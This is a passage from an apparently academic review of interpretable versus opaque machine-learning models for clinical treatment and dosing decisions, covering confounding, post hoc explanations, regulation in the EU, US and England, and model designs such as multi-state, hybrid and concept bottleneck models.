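A trial can still show an overall benefit when a model harms some patients. Suppose doctors follow a model's advice for 1,000 patients, and mortality falls by 3 percentage points among 900 of them but rises by 10 points among the other 100. That is 27 fewer deaths in the first group and 10 more in the second, or 17 fewer overall. A trial can also miss rare harms entirely. If a model makes a fatal mistake in one patient in 2,000, a trial with 1,000 patients in the model's arm has a 61% chance of including no such patient. Someone who could read the model might spot either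 fault beforehand, as doctors spotted the asthma rule.

The last step of the argument runs together assumptions and structure, which a reviewer inspects in different ways. Assumptions about the records, such as the assumption that doctors acted only on what they wrote down, describe the hospital. A developer can publish them in full for a model that nobody can read. Take the g-formula, the standard equation for the step-by-step averaging that treatment-confounder feedback requires:

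$$E[Y^{\bar a}] = \sum_{\bar l} E[Y \mid \bar l, \bar a]\,\prod_t P(l_t \mid \bar l_{t-1}, \bar a_{t-1})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the treatment plan and $\bar l$ is one possible course of the patient's measurements. Anyone can examine the formula and the conditions under which it works, even if a large neural network estimates its probabilities.

Structure is harder to document, because a developer may not know that the latent state has lost a confounder. Some developers try to remove bias by training a network to keep information that predicts the outcome and discard information that reveals which treatment the doctors chose. But severity often reveals the doctors' choice, so the network may discard some information about severity too. Feng and colleagues describe a large 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues found that this kind of balancing did not reliably improve predictions about other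 treatments, and that ordinary training sometimes did better.

Interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound treatment claim. The earlier model that made a vasopressor look harmful was interpretable, and reading a model cannot reveal frailty that nobody recorded. Interpretability can help people catch certain errors early, but it is less useful when other evidence would catch them too.

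### Interpretable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sets out two main reasons for this view: post hoc explanations often misrepresent the model, and the extra accuracy expected from an opaque model may disappear once developers choose their variables and data more carefully. Rudin considers a model interpretable if it is constrained so that a person can understand it. For example, a developer might limit the number of inputs, or require that the predicted risk never falls as a measurement gets worse.

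If Rudin is right that interpretable models can be about as accurate as black-box models, a hospital gives up very little by requiring them, and most of the case against the requirement fails. How often this is true of trajectory models has to be tested.

Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, take a similar position on medicine as a whole. They want interpretability to be a basic design criterion for any system that supports clinical decisions, because a black box may rely on spurious correlations that nobody detects until they cause errors in practice. Much of their evidence comes from models that predict survival or tumour growth. One family of models measures the similarity between two patients separately for each group of related genes, then combines the measures:

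$$K(x_i, x_j) = \sum_m \beta_m K_m(x_i, x_j)$$

The weight $\beta_m$ shows how much the model relies on gene group $m$. A biologist can learn a lot from this, but it is much less informative for a doctor choosing a dose because it doesn't show what a treatment would do. The paper therefore supports requiring interpretable forecasts more strongly than requiring interpretable treatment advice. Bektaş and Gönen also ask for tests on patients from other institutions and a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, so they do not treat interpretability as enough.

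A milder rule is to prefer the interpretable model when it performs about as well. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) endorse this rule in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, a paper on the work of an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. For the group, data scientists built three models to predict heart attacks from the synthetic records of 10,000 people. The rule clearly favors logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.90, over the neural network, which had an AUC of 0.80 and was the hardest of the three to interpret. But the rule cannot settle the choice between logistic regression and a random forest, because the random forest performed better and the researchers rated it between the other two for interpretability. It had an AUC of 0.96, and 83% of the people it flagged had had a heart attack, compared with 46% for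 logistic regression.

### Medicine's own opaque treatments

Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against a blanket requirement for interpretability. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarize his argument fairly in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. London therefore thinks that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit.

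Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A clinician who reads a model and trusts it because its reasoning seems sensible could make the same kind of mistake.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful objection to a total ban on opaque systems. They reply that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because the result also depends on what clinicians do with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinicians alone choose correctly in 75% of cases. An opaque model is right in 90%, but they follow it only half the time, whether or not it is right. Together they get $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 75 = 82.5\%$. A readable model is right in only 86% of cases, but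 they follow it 80% of the time, and get $0.8 \times 86 + 0.2 \times 75 = 83.8\%$, so the less accurate model leads to more correct decisions. If clinicians followed both models equally often, the opaque one would do better. The reply therefore depends on how clinicians behave, which only experiments can show.

Grote doubts that a trial of a model is as informative to a hospital as a trial of a drug. A model that worked in one hospital may fail in another in the same city, because staff there label data differently or treat different patients. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that a model for diabetic eye disease could not grade, although the model had outperformed specialists during its development. Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials transfer. The Thai example is weak support for interpretability, since an interpretable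 model would have had the same trouble with dark photographs, and staff could see the problem without inspecting the model.

A better reason to distinguish models from drugs is that a doctor who prescribes aspirin knows what the patient will get, even without knowing how aspirin works. The doctor can notice a tenfold error in the dose before the patient takes it. An opaque dosing policy may recommend something different for every patient, and nobody can say in general what it will recommend. A trial can still show that patients do better under the policy, but the doctor is less likely to recognise when it goes wrong.

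### Adding an explanation afterwards

In 2021, two groups warned against relying on post hoc explanations, which a hospital might add to an accurate black box instead of choosing an interpretable model. Grote reports that Boris Babic and colleagues advised health professionals to be wary of such explanations and to concentrate on whether the model is safe and effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called the available methods a false hope for decisions about individual patients and recommended rigorous validation instead. Both warnings count against requiring an explanation for every black box, but they do not by themselves favour interpretable models, since a developer could respond by testing the black box more thoroughly.

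Hatherley and colleagues explain why the explanations disappoint. They only approximate the model, so a doctor has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the prediction. Even a correct explanation can be useless. If a program highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to predict high risk, a doctor who disagrees still has little reason to accept the prediction. Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a model reached an answer, from a justification, which gives a reason to think the answer is good. For example, low blood pressure may be the main reason a model recommended far too much vasopressor, but that doesn't justify the dose.

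*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, presents the opposing case that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make clinicians more accurate when they work with it, and help them justify their decisions.

Approximate explanations are clearly useful to developers. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that many models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on things like text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote thinks that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, can be very useful for spotting such glaring faults, though they cannot show how the model works as a whole. But evidence that explanations help developers does not show that they help at the bedside, because a developer who sees a suspicious heatmap can run more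 tests, while a doctor with a patient in shock has no time to do so.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that trusting an algorithm doesn't require understanding how it works internally. Suppose a second program, P, produces a readable account of an opaque algorithm, A. A doctor who believes the account needs some reason to think that P describes A correctly. But P is also a program whose workings the doctor can't follow, so the doctor has the same problem with P as with A. Durán and Jongsma propose trusting an algorithm's results when evidence from outside the algorithm shows that the process producing them is reliable. According to Grote, the evidence they would accept includes verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

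Their objection is strong against post hoc explanations but much weaker against a simple interpretable model, such as the four-state model of sepsis, because a doctor can read its rates without a second program to explain them.

Reliability is also harder to establish for treatment than for diagnosis. One of Durán and Jongsma's examples is an algorithm that detects skin cancer in images, and a biopsy can show whether it was right. No such test exists for a dose of vasopressor, because whether the patient lives or dies, another dose might have led to the same outcome. A hospital therefore has to compare groups of patients instead of counting correct answers. Grote adds that the proposal is too vague. By its formal definition, a reliable model need only be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a small improvement on a bad predecessor would qualify.

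Durán and Jongsma regard a reliable result as necessary but not sufficient for deciding what a doctor should do, because the doctor still has to work out which action is desirable. For example, a doctor with a correct forecast that aggressive treatment will prolong a patient's life still needs to know whether the patient wants it.

Grote argues that opacity matters when it interferes with a purpose, such as ensuring that a model works on new patients. Grote admits that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Larger and more varied training data might be enough, although medical datasets are usually small. Developers can also probe an opaque model, as when the developers of a model that predicts acute kidney injury set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how its predictions changed. Grote considers this check useful but not a guarantee, because the model has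 so many variables.

Transparency has a clearer role when clinicians must decide whether to override a model, because they need some idea of whether it relies on medically sensible factors. Grote conditionally prefers interpretability by design, mainly in hybrids that combine a neural network with readable parts, and wants more studies to show that patients benefit. The preference should be conditional because a hybrid may be readable in one part but opaque in the part that determines the dose.

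### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require every clinical system to explain each output. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for hospitals and other deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and limitations, but they have to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override it. A provider could try to meet these duties with an interpretable model, but neither article requires one.

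Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. A sepsis dosing model would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, not because it is listed in Annex III, so Article 86 would not normally apply to it. Even where the right applies, the deployer has to explain only decisions about a person, not every output of the model.

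Under the 2024 text, the rules were to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the maker of a dosing model that is high-risk only as a medical device. A hospital with a triage system needs to check which timetable is in force.

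In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the reasoning of decision-support software helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot qualify for the exclusion. An opaque model that fails the review condition remains a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate, but failing the condition does not make it illegal.

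The FDA's 2022 guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026, recommended giving professionals a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the validation results. A developer could write much of that for a neural network. The 2022 version also treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, so a dosing model for septic shock probably would not have qualified.

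England's health service has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The 2018 versions of both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, but neither requires an interpretable model. Alattal and colleagues note that the MHRA treats AI as a medical device if its purpose is diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, but that it is unclear how the requirements for clinical evidence apply to such systems. Their preference for interpretable models is non-binding advice. In all three jurisdictions, then, developers, hospitals and safety case reviewers largely decide whether to require an interpretable model.

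### When to insist on it

The case for the requirement varies with the model and its use:

| | Stronger case | Weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Recommends a series of treatments | Forecasts something that staff can soon check |
| Trial evidence | None, or only for an earlier version | A randomised trial of this version in similar hospitals |
| Difference from usual care | Often recommends doses that doctors rarely give | Chooses among common doses |
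| Possible harm | Rare and severe, so a trial could miss it | Common enough for monitoring to detect quickly |
| Available alternatives | A readable model performs about as well | The opaque model clearly does more for patients |
| Most likely errors | Ones a clinician would recognise on reading the model | Unrecorded confounding, which reading cannot reveal |

For the patient with pneumonia, a dosing model supported only by old records falls mostly in the middle column. Its advice applies over many steps, nobody can check a single dose against a right answer, and a serious mistake could kill the patient. The case for requiring interpretability is much weaker for an alarm that predicts low blood pressure within the hour, as long as staff measure the pressure before they treat.

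A hospital could make interpretability the default for dosing models and let developers earn an exception with a randomised trial. The exception would cover only the version tested in the trial, since retraining can change the policy. Developers would still have to publish their assumptions about the records, which they can do no matter how opaque the model is.

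## Building a patient trajectory that can be inspected

A hospital that makes interpretability the default for dosing models still has to decide which kinds of interpretable model to accept. Designs differ in how much of the model people fix in advance rather than learn from training data. The most constrained models have so few numbers that a doctor can check them all, but they may be too simple for the disease. With very few constraints, a model can fit almost any pattern, including those caused by staff habits.

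### Multi-state models

A multi-state model sorts patients into a few named states and gives the probability of each move between them. All it needs from the record is each patient's state at each time. Suppose that the staff of a ward class every patient each morning as stable, deteriorating or dead, and that a developer counts how often patients moved between these states from one day to the next:

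| State today | Stable tomorrow | Deteriorating tomorrow | Dead tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deteriorating | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A stable patient can be stable two days later by staying stable throughout ($0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.81$) or by deteriorating and recovering ($0.09 \times 0.30 = 0.027$), for a total probability of 0.837. The same calculation gives 0.135 for deteriorating and 0.028 for dead. With the table written as a matrix $P$, these three probabilities are the top row of $P^2$, and the top row of $P^n$ is the forecast for $n$ days ahead.

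Suppose a doctor on the ward reads the table and objects that far fewer than 30% of deteriorating patients recover overnight. The developer checks the records and finds that the 0.30 comes from 120 recoveries in 400 patient-days. In 40 of those cases the patient had gone to a hospice and died there within a day, but the database counted everyone who left the ward alive as stable. Counting those 40 as deaths changes the row to (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). A stable patient's two-day risk of death rises from 2.8% to 3.7%, while a deteriorating patient's almost doubles, from 16.3% to 32.2%. The doctor could prompt this correction without knowing any statistics because the disputed number had a clinical meaning.

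Patients also change state between mornings, so statisticians often work in continuous time. Feng and colleagues give the general form:

$$\frac{d}{dt}P(s,t) = P(s,t)\,Q(t)$$

Here $P(s,t)$ contains the probability of each move between times $s$ and $t$, and $Q(t)$ contains the rate of each move at time $t$. A doctor can dispute a rate in $Q(t)$ just as they can dispute an entry in the table.

The probabilities in the table depend only on a patient's current state, so a patient who has been deteriorating for a week gets the same chance of recovery as one who got worse this morning. The developer could add a state for long deterioration, or a separate table for each treatment, but each addition leaves fewer patients from which to estimate each entry. The AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations, has about 14 million possible entries ($750 \times 750 \times 25$), far more than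 anyone can read.

### Joint models

Sorting patients into states throws away detail. A lactate of 2.1 and one of 3.9 might both count as "raised", although the second is much more worrying. A joint model keeps the measurements, and ties the path of a biomarker such as lactate to the rate at which patients die. It has three equations:

$$y_i(t_{ij}) = m_i(t_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$m_i(t) = x_i(t)^\top \beta + z_i(t)^\top b_i$$

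$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,\exp\!\big(\gamma^\top w_i + \alpha\, m_i(t)\big)$$

In the first, $y_i(t_{ij})$ is the $j$-th measurement for patient $i$, taken at time $t_{ij}$. It equals the patient's true level $m_i$ plus a random measurement error $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

The second equation describes the path of the true level. The variables in $x_i(t)$, such as time and age, have effects $\beta$ that are the same for everyone. The variables in $z_i(t)$, usually a constant and time, have effects $b_i$ that describe how patient $i$ departs from the average.

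In the third, $\lambda_i(t)$ is the patient's death rate at time $t$, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline rate. The patient's fixed characteristics $w_i$ raise or lower the rate according to the weights $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the biomarker is linked to death.

In an invented example, the average patient's lactate starts at 3 mmol/L and falls by 0.1 an hour, while the patient with pneumonia starts at 4 and falls by only 0.05 an hour. After ten hours the average is 2.0 and this patient's level is 3.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the patient's death rate is $\exp(0.3 \times 1.5) \approx 1.57$ times that of an average patient with the same characteristics. Each new lactate result changes the estimate of $b_i$, which changes the forecast. Feng and colleagues say these models give some of the clearest accounts of how a forecast should change as results arrive.

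A doctor can question the average path, the patient's own path or the value of $\alpha$. However, a straight line cannot follow a sudden collapse, and Feng and colleagues say that joint models are hard to scale to the many variables in a hospital record. Doctors could also easily misread $\alpha$ as the effect of treatment. It measures how much more often patients with high lactate die, not how many deaths a treatment that lowers lactate would prevent.

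### Known physiology inside a neural network

Hospitals need readable models, and Feng and colleagues propose hybrids, which place clinically meaningful states, or limits on how states may change, inside a flexible neural network. They do not build one, but Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) built one for propofol, a common anaesthetic, in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*.

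Pharmacologists already have equations for propofol. They divide the body into three compartments (blood and well-supplied organs, muscle, and fat) and describe how fast the drug moves between them. A further equation describes the delay before it acts on the brain:

$$\frac{dC_e}{dt} = k_{e0}\,(C_p - C_e)$$

Here $C_p$ is the concentration in the blood, $C_e$ the concentration where the drug acts, and $k_{e0}$ the rate at which the second catches up with the first. The hybrid keeps such equations and adds learned corrections:

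$$\frac{dX}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(X) + f_{\text{learned}}(X) + \big[g_{\text{known}}(X) + g_{\text{learned}}(X)\big]\,u(t)$$

The state $X$ contains the amounts of drug in the body, and $u(t)$ is the infusion. The terms in $f$ describe what happens without further treatment, and those in $g$ describe what the treatment adds. Networks trained this way can learn to bypass the known equations, so Meir and colleagues fixed those equations first and trained only the corrections.

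They tested the hybrid on 12,155 patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital database who had received propofol. The patients' ages, weights and other characteristics were real, but the drug concentrations came from a simulator, a modern set of equations that other researchers had fitted to about 1,000 people. The hybrid's known part was an older set of equations fitted to 24 healthy adults. Each model had to choose the dose that would bring a patient closest to a target concentration. The networks trained only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less.

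A plain neural network chose the best doses for patients like those in training, but the hybrid did better for patients who were older or heavier. For patients who were both, the plain network did worse than every other method, including the old equations alone. The experiment is somewhat biased towards the hybrid, because the simulator belongs to the same family of equations as the hybrid's known part. Still, it supports the idea that known physiology helps most where data are scarce, which is also where a dosing model is most dangerous.

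Meir and colleagues assume that nobody changes the dose in response to how the patient is doing. That assumption may be reasonable for the first few minutes of an anaesthetic, but it rules out treatment-confounder feedback, so their method cannot be applied directly to sepsis care.

The learned corrections are also ordinary neural networks that nobody can read. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) warn in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* that a hybrid can quickly lose the causal grounding of its known equations as its flexible part grows. They penalise the model during training whenever it ranks treatments in an order that experts know to be wrong, which doesn't require knowing the exact size of the effects. For blood glucose after exercise in people with type 1 diabetes, the penalised model kept the treatments in a valid order and predicted as well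 as the best existing models. A reviewer of any hybrid should ask how large the learned corrections are compared with the known terms, because if they are larger, the readable equations describe very little of what the model does.

A program can also search for equations short enough to write down. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes earlier work that found such equations for individual patients under different treatments. The paper criticises this and other equation-based methods for giving a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. Without that measure, it is hard for a model to abstain.

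### Named clinical concepts, and what leaks past them

Much of intensive care can't be described with trusted equations, but doctors have named concepts they trust, such as shock. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to turn the patient's record into scores for such concepts, then predicts the outcome from the scores alone. For the patient with pneumonia, the scores might be 0.9 for shock, 0.8 for respiratory failure and 0.2 for kidney injury. A doctor who knows that the patient has stopped passing urine can raise the kidney injury score to 1 and see how the forecast changes.

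Concepts for trajectories have to describe change over time. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) turns each series of measurements into summaries a doctor would recognise, such as the share of measured time a value was above a critical threshold. These summaries are the inputs to a logistic regression. *TRACE* (2026) applies a concept bottleneck to repeated brain scans to assess whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment.

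Classical concept models need people to label the concepts in the training data, which is slow and expensive. In *ConceptTS* (2026), a large language model proposes named concepts and writes executable rules to label them. The system in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) learns recurring patterns from recordings without labels, so a clinician may still have to work out what each pattern means.

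In all such models, a score can carry information beyond what its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives a shock score of 0.93 to patients who had blood tests at 4 am, and 0.88 to patients in equally severe shock who had them at 4 pm. A doctor reads both scores as "in shock", but the last part of the model can distinguish the two groups and use the difference to predict who will die.

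Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the outcome, the score leaks when

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y),$$

that is, when the score reveals more about the outcome than the concept itself could. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

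Leakage arises because developers often train both halves of the model together, on a loss of the form

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{outcome}}.$$

A small $\lambda$ lets the model distort its concepts to improve its predictions. Parisini and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which the outcome is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the outcome more closely than they followed the concept. Scores can also pick up hidden information about the outcome when the list of concepts omits something important, or when the scores can hold too much information. Concept embedding models, for instance, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. They often predict as well as an unrestricted network, but Parisini and colleagues found that this is mainly because of hidden information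 about the outcome.

Their clinical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may learn to encode clues about spread in the grade. A doctor who then corrects a wrong grade also changes those clues, and the recommendation may shift for a reason unrelated to grade.

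The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no and train the two halves of the model separately. Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, such "hard" concept models cannot leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the rounding an ad hoc way to impose a limit that ordinary concept models lack.

Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the loss is often too large. A model cannot reliably recognise a reptile if its concepts don't include "scales", and real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In tests on photographs of birds, the models that allowed the least leakage lost the most accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga would therefore allow leakage as long as the model still predicts well after a person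 has set all the concepts to their true values, and shows that models can be trained to do this. The paper also points out that when concepts are missing, the remaining ones cannot fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage.

That is a reasonable position for identifying birds, but much less so for choosing doses. The hidden information that most improves predictions on old records may well be about staff habits, such as the hour of the blood test. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about such shortcuts are legitimate and does not try to refute them, arguing that they apply to neural networks in general. For a dosing model, hard concepts seem the better default. If accuracy then drops sharply, the developer learns that an important concept is missing, and can ask clinicians what it is and add it by name.

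### Reading a predicted curve

Some developers leave the network free and constrain only the shape of its output. TIMEVIEW, from Kacprzyk, Liu and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Transparent Time Series Forecasting*, predicts a whole curve, such as a tumour's volume over a year, from facts known at the start, such as age, weight and dose. A neural network $h$ turns these facts, $x$, into a short list of numbers (nine in most of the experiments), and each number sets the height of one fixed, smooth hump $\phi_b$:

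$$\hat{y}(t) = \sum_b h_b(x)\,\phi_b(t)$$

The sum is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, so a program can work out exactly where it rises, falls or bends. The program then describes each stretch with one of seven shapes, such as "rising and levelling off". A tumour curve might fall, reach its lowest point at six months and rise again. By changing one or two inputs at a time, a doctor can find the dose at which the tumour would stop regrowing, or see how the lowest point moves with the patient's age.

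Kacprzyk and colleagues compared TIMEVIEW with black boxes and other transparent models on seven datasets, three of them medical. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better:

| Predicted curve | TIMEVIEW | Best black box | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood level of tacrolimus, a transplant drug (90 samples) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Survival over time (1,000 people) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
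| Tumour volume (2,000 simulated patients) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

TIMEVIEW lost a little accuracy on the two datasets that came from real patients and none on the simulated one. The researchers had generated the survival curves with a random survival forest trained on the original patients, rather than observing them directly. A decision tree at most five levels deep did as well as TIMEVIEW on the drug data and better on the survival data, so TIMEVIEW's advantage over simpler readable models is clearest when curves take many different shapes, as they did for the simulated tumours.

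The network $h$ remains opaque. A doctor can see how the prediction changes as one or two inputs vary, but with eight or more inputs nobody can look at every combination. TIMEVIEW also accepts only inputs that are fixed at the start. It could take the pneumonia patient's readings at 14:00 and a planned dose, but not the changing record of the hours before, and it cannot represent a change to that plan at 18:00.

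### Reading a hidden path

TrajSurv does accept a changing record. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSurv*, used it to predict death in hospital from the first 36 hours of 53 clinical measurements. Its latent state $z$ moves continuously, pushed by changes in the measurements $X$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f_\theta(z)\,\frac{dX}{dt}$$

The network $f_\theta$ produces a table of numbers with one column for each measurement. The column for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, shows how fast and in which direction the latent state moves as creatinine rises. Two measurements with similar columns move the latent state in similar directions. A second network estimates the risk of death from the final state.

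Zeng and colleagues added a training objective to make nearby latent states clinically similar, since nothing described so far would do so. The objective uses the SOFA score, which grades the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and draws together the latent states of patients with similar scores and recent trends. Without it, the latent states matched the SOFA scores well at the end of the 36 hours but much less well in the middle.

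Blood urea nitrogen, bilirubin, white cell count, creatinine and haematocrit had the longest columns when averaged over many patients. The columns for creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail, pointed in similar directions. Zeng and colleagues grouped the paths and found four kinds of patient: severe but quickly improving, severe throughout, mild throughout, and mild and slowly improving. The first group had the best survival, even compared with the mild groups.

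The paths let a clinician ask who those patients are. One of the paper's two example patients belongs to that group and had just had coronary bypass surgery. If many of the others were also waking up after planned operations, the group would reflect the reason for admission more than the course of a disease.

TrajSurv predicted survival well, as measured by the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. On 20,258 admissions in the MIMIC-III database, it scored 0.803, compared with 0.784 for a random survival forest and 0.772 for the best of the other deep networks. On 116,503 admissions in another American database, eICU, it scored 0.823, compared with 0.818 for the runner-up. Its predicted probabilities were slightly worse than the forest's on MIMIC-III, with a Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) of 0.056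 against 0.053. When the researchers trained it on MIMIC-III and tested it on 4,000 eICU patients, its C-index fell to 0.760.

Zeng and colleagues list the dependence on SOFA as a limitation, since many fields of medicine have no such score. SOFA also complicates treatment decisions because it grades circulation partly by vasopressor dose, so states that follow SOFA partly describe what the doctors did. The researchers kept only hours with more than 20 measurements, which are probably the hours when staff were paying the most attention. They also warn that the average columns may not fit an individual patient, so a doctor cannot use them to explain one patient's forecast.

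### World models that simulate treatment

Clinical world models are at the unconstrained end. They predict how a patient's state will change after each possible treatment, so that people or programs can test plans in simulation. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes one trained on 20,092 intensive care stays for sepsis. A recurrent neural network compresses the patient's history into a latent state, from which one output predicts the next set of vital signs and laboratory values and another predicts later outcomes. A doctor can read the predicted blood pressure at 18:00 but cannot interpret the latent state that produced it.

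The patient model in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.937, and its simulated patients stayed in intensive care about as long on average as real ones. But the simulation was biased in how often patients had support events, so the high AUC for deaths did not mean that the model simulated every aspect of care correctly.

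Even specifying a different treatment for such a model is difficult. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 945,707 patient-hours of the kind of data that one world model, Clin-JEPA, learns from. Treatment variables in these data depend on one another. For example, 20 settings of the dialysis machine appear only in hours when the patient is on dialysis. The record also contains a summary that converts all vasopressors into one equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If someone removes a vasopressor from the pneumonia patient's record but forgets to change the summary, the record describes a contradictory treatment, and the model will still produce a prediction from it.

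Wang and colleagues measured the effect of bundles at 1,019 moments when staff put a patient on a ventilator. In one version they changed a single ventilator setting, and in another they copied all the recorded settings from the real patient whose previous 24 hours were most similar. Changing the oxygen setting alone moved the predicted next state by about 3%, and copying the whole bundle moved it by about 5%. The bundle had a larger effect than any of the five settings changed alone, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change to the model's input.

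A safety reviewer who tests an opaque model by editing one input at a time could therefore conclude that the model barely responds to treatment, when the test itself causes the weak response. Wang and colleagues add that a larger response does not show that the prediction is correct.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The effect of interpretability on accuracy has varied in the results so far. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model was at least as accurate as random forests. TIMEVIEW was slightly less accurate than the best black boxes on real medical data, and the propofol hybrid was worse than a plain network on familiar patients but better on unfamiliar ones. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues summarise several of their own studies. They found some trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but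 its size varied between prediction tasks.

A single accuracy figure can also hide how much worse a readable model performs. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) compares several methods for predicting sepsis. A neural network was right in 65.0% of cases and logistic regression, the more readable model, in 62.6%. But the network identified 48% of the true sepsis cases, while logistic regression identified only 14%. About 37% of all cases were positive, so always predicting "no sepsis" would have been right 62.8% of the time.

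Logistic regression may have missed cases because of its alarm threshold rather than its readability. A lower threshold would have found more cases but raised more false alarms. One of the simple checklists in the same comparison found 66% of cases, although its overall accuracy was only 56.5%. A developer who wants to show how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable should therefore compare models at the same rate of false alarms and report how many patients each one misses.

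The comparison should also include patients unlike those in the training data. If Meir and colleagues had tested the models only on patients similar to the training data, they would have concluded that the plain network was best.

### Why a readable structure does not remove confounding

A multi-state model with a single state for shock would make the vasopressor in the earlier 200-patient example look harmful, however easy its numbers were to read. Any of these designs can produce the same error. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that the difference between two simulated treatments may reflect which patients doctors chose to treat, changes in the patients' condition over time, or unrecorded treatments.

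Splitting shock into mild and severe would fix the example. If a multi-state model has separate transition probabilities for each treatment, and its states contain everything that influenced both the doctors' treatment decisions and the outcome, running it forward under a fixed plan is the same calculation as the g-formula. It handles treatment-confounder feedback correctly as long as there is enough overlap. A neural network with the same information in its latent state could do the calculation too. In both cases, the answer's correctness depends on what the state contains, and a readable model only makes that easier to check.

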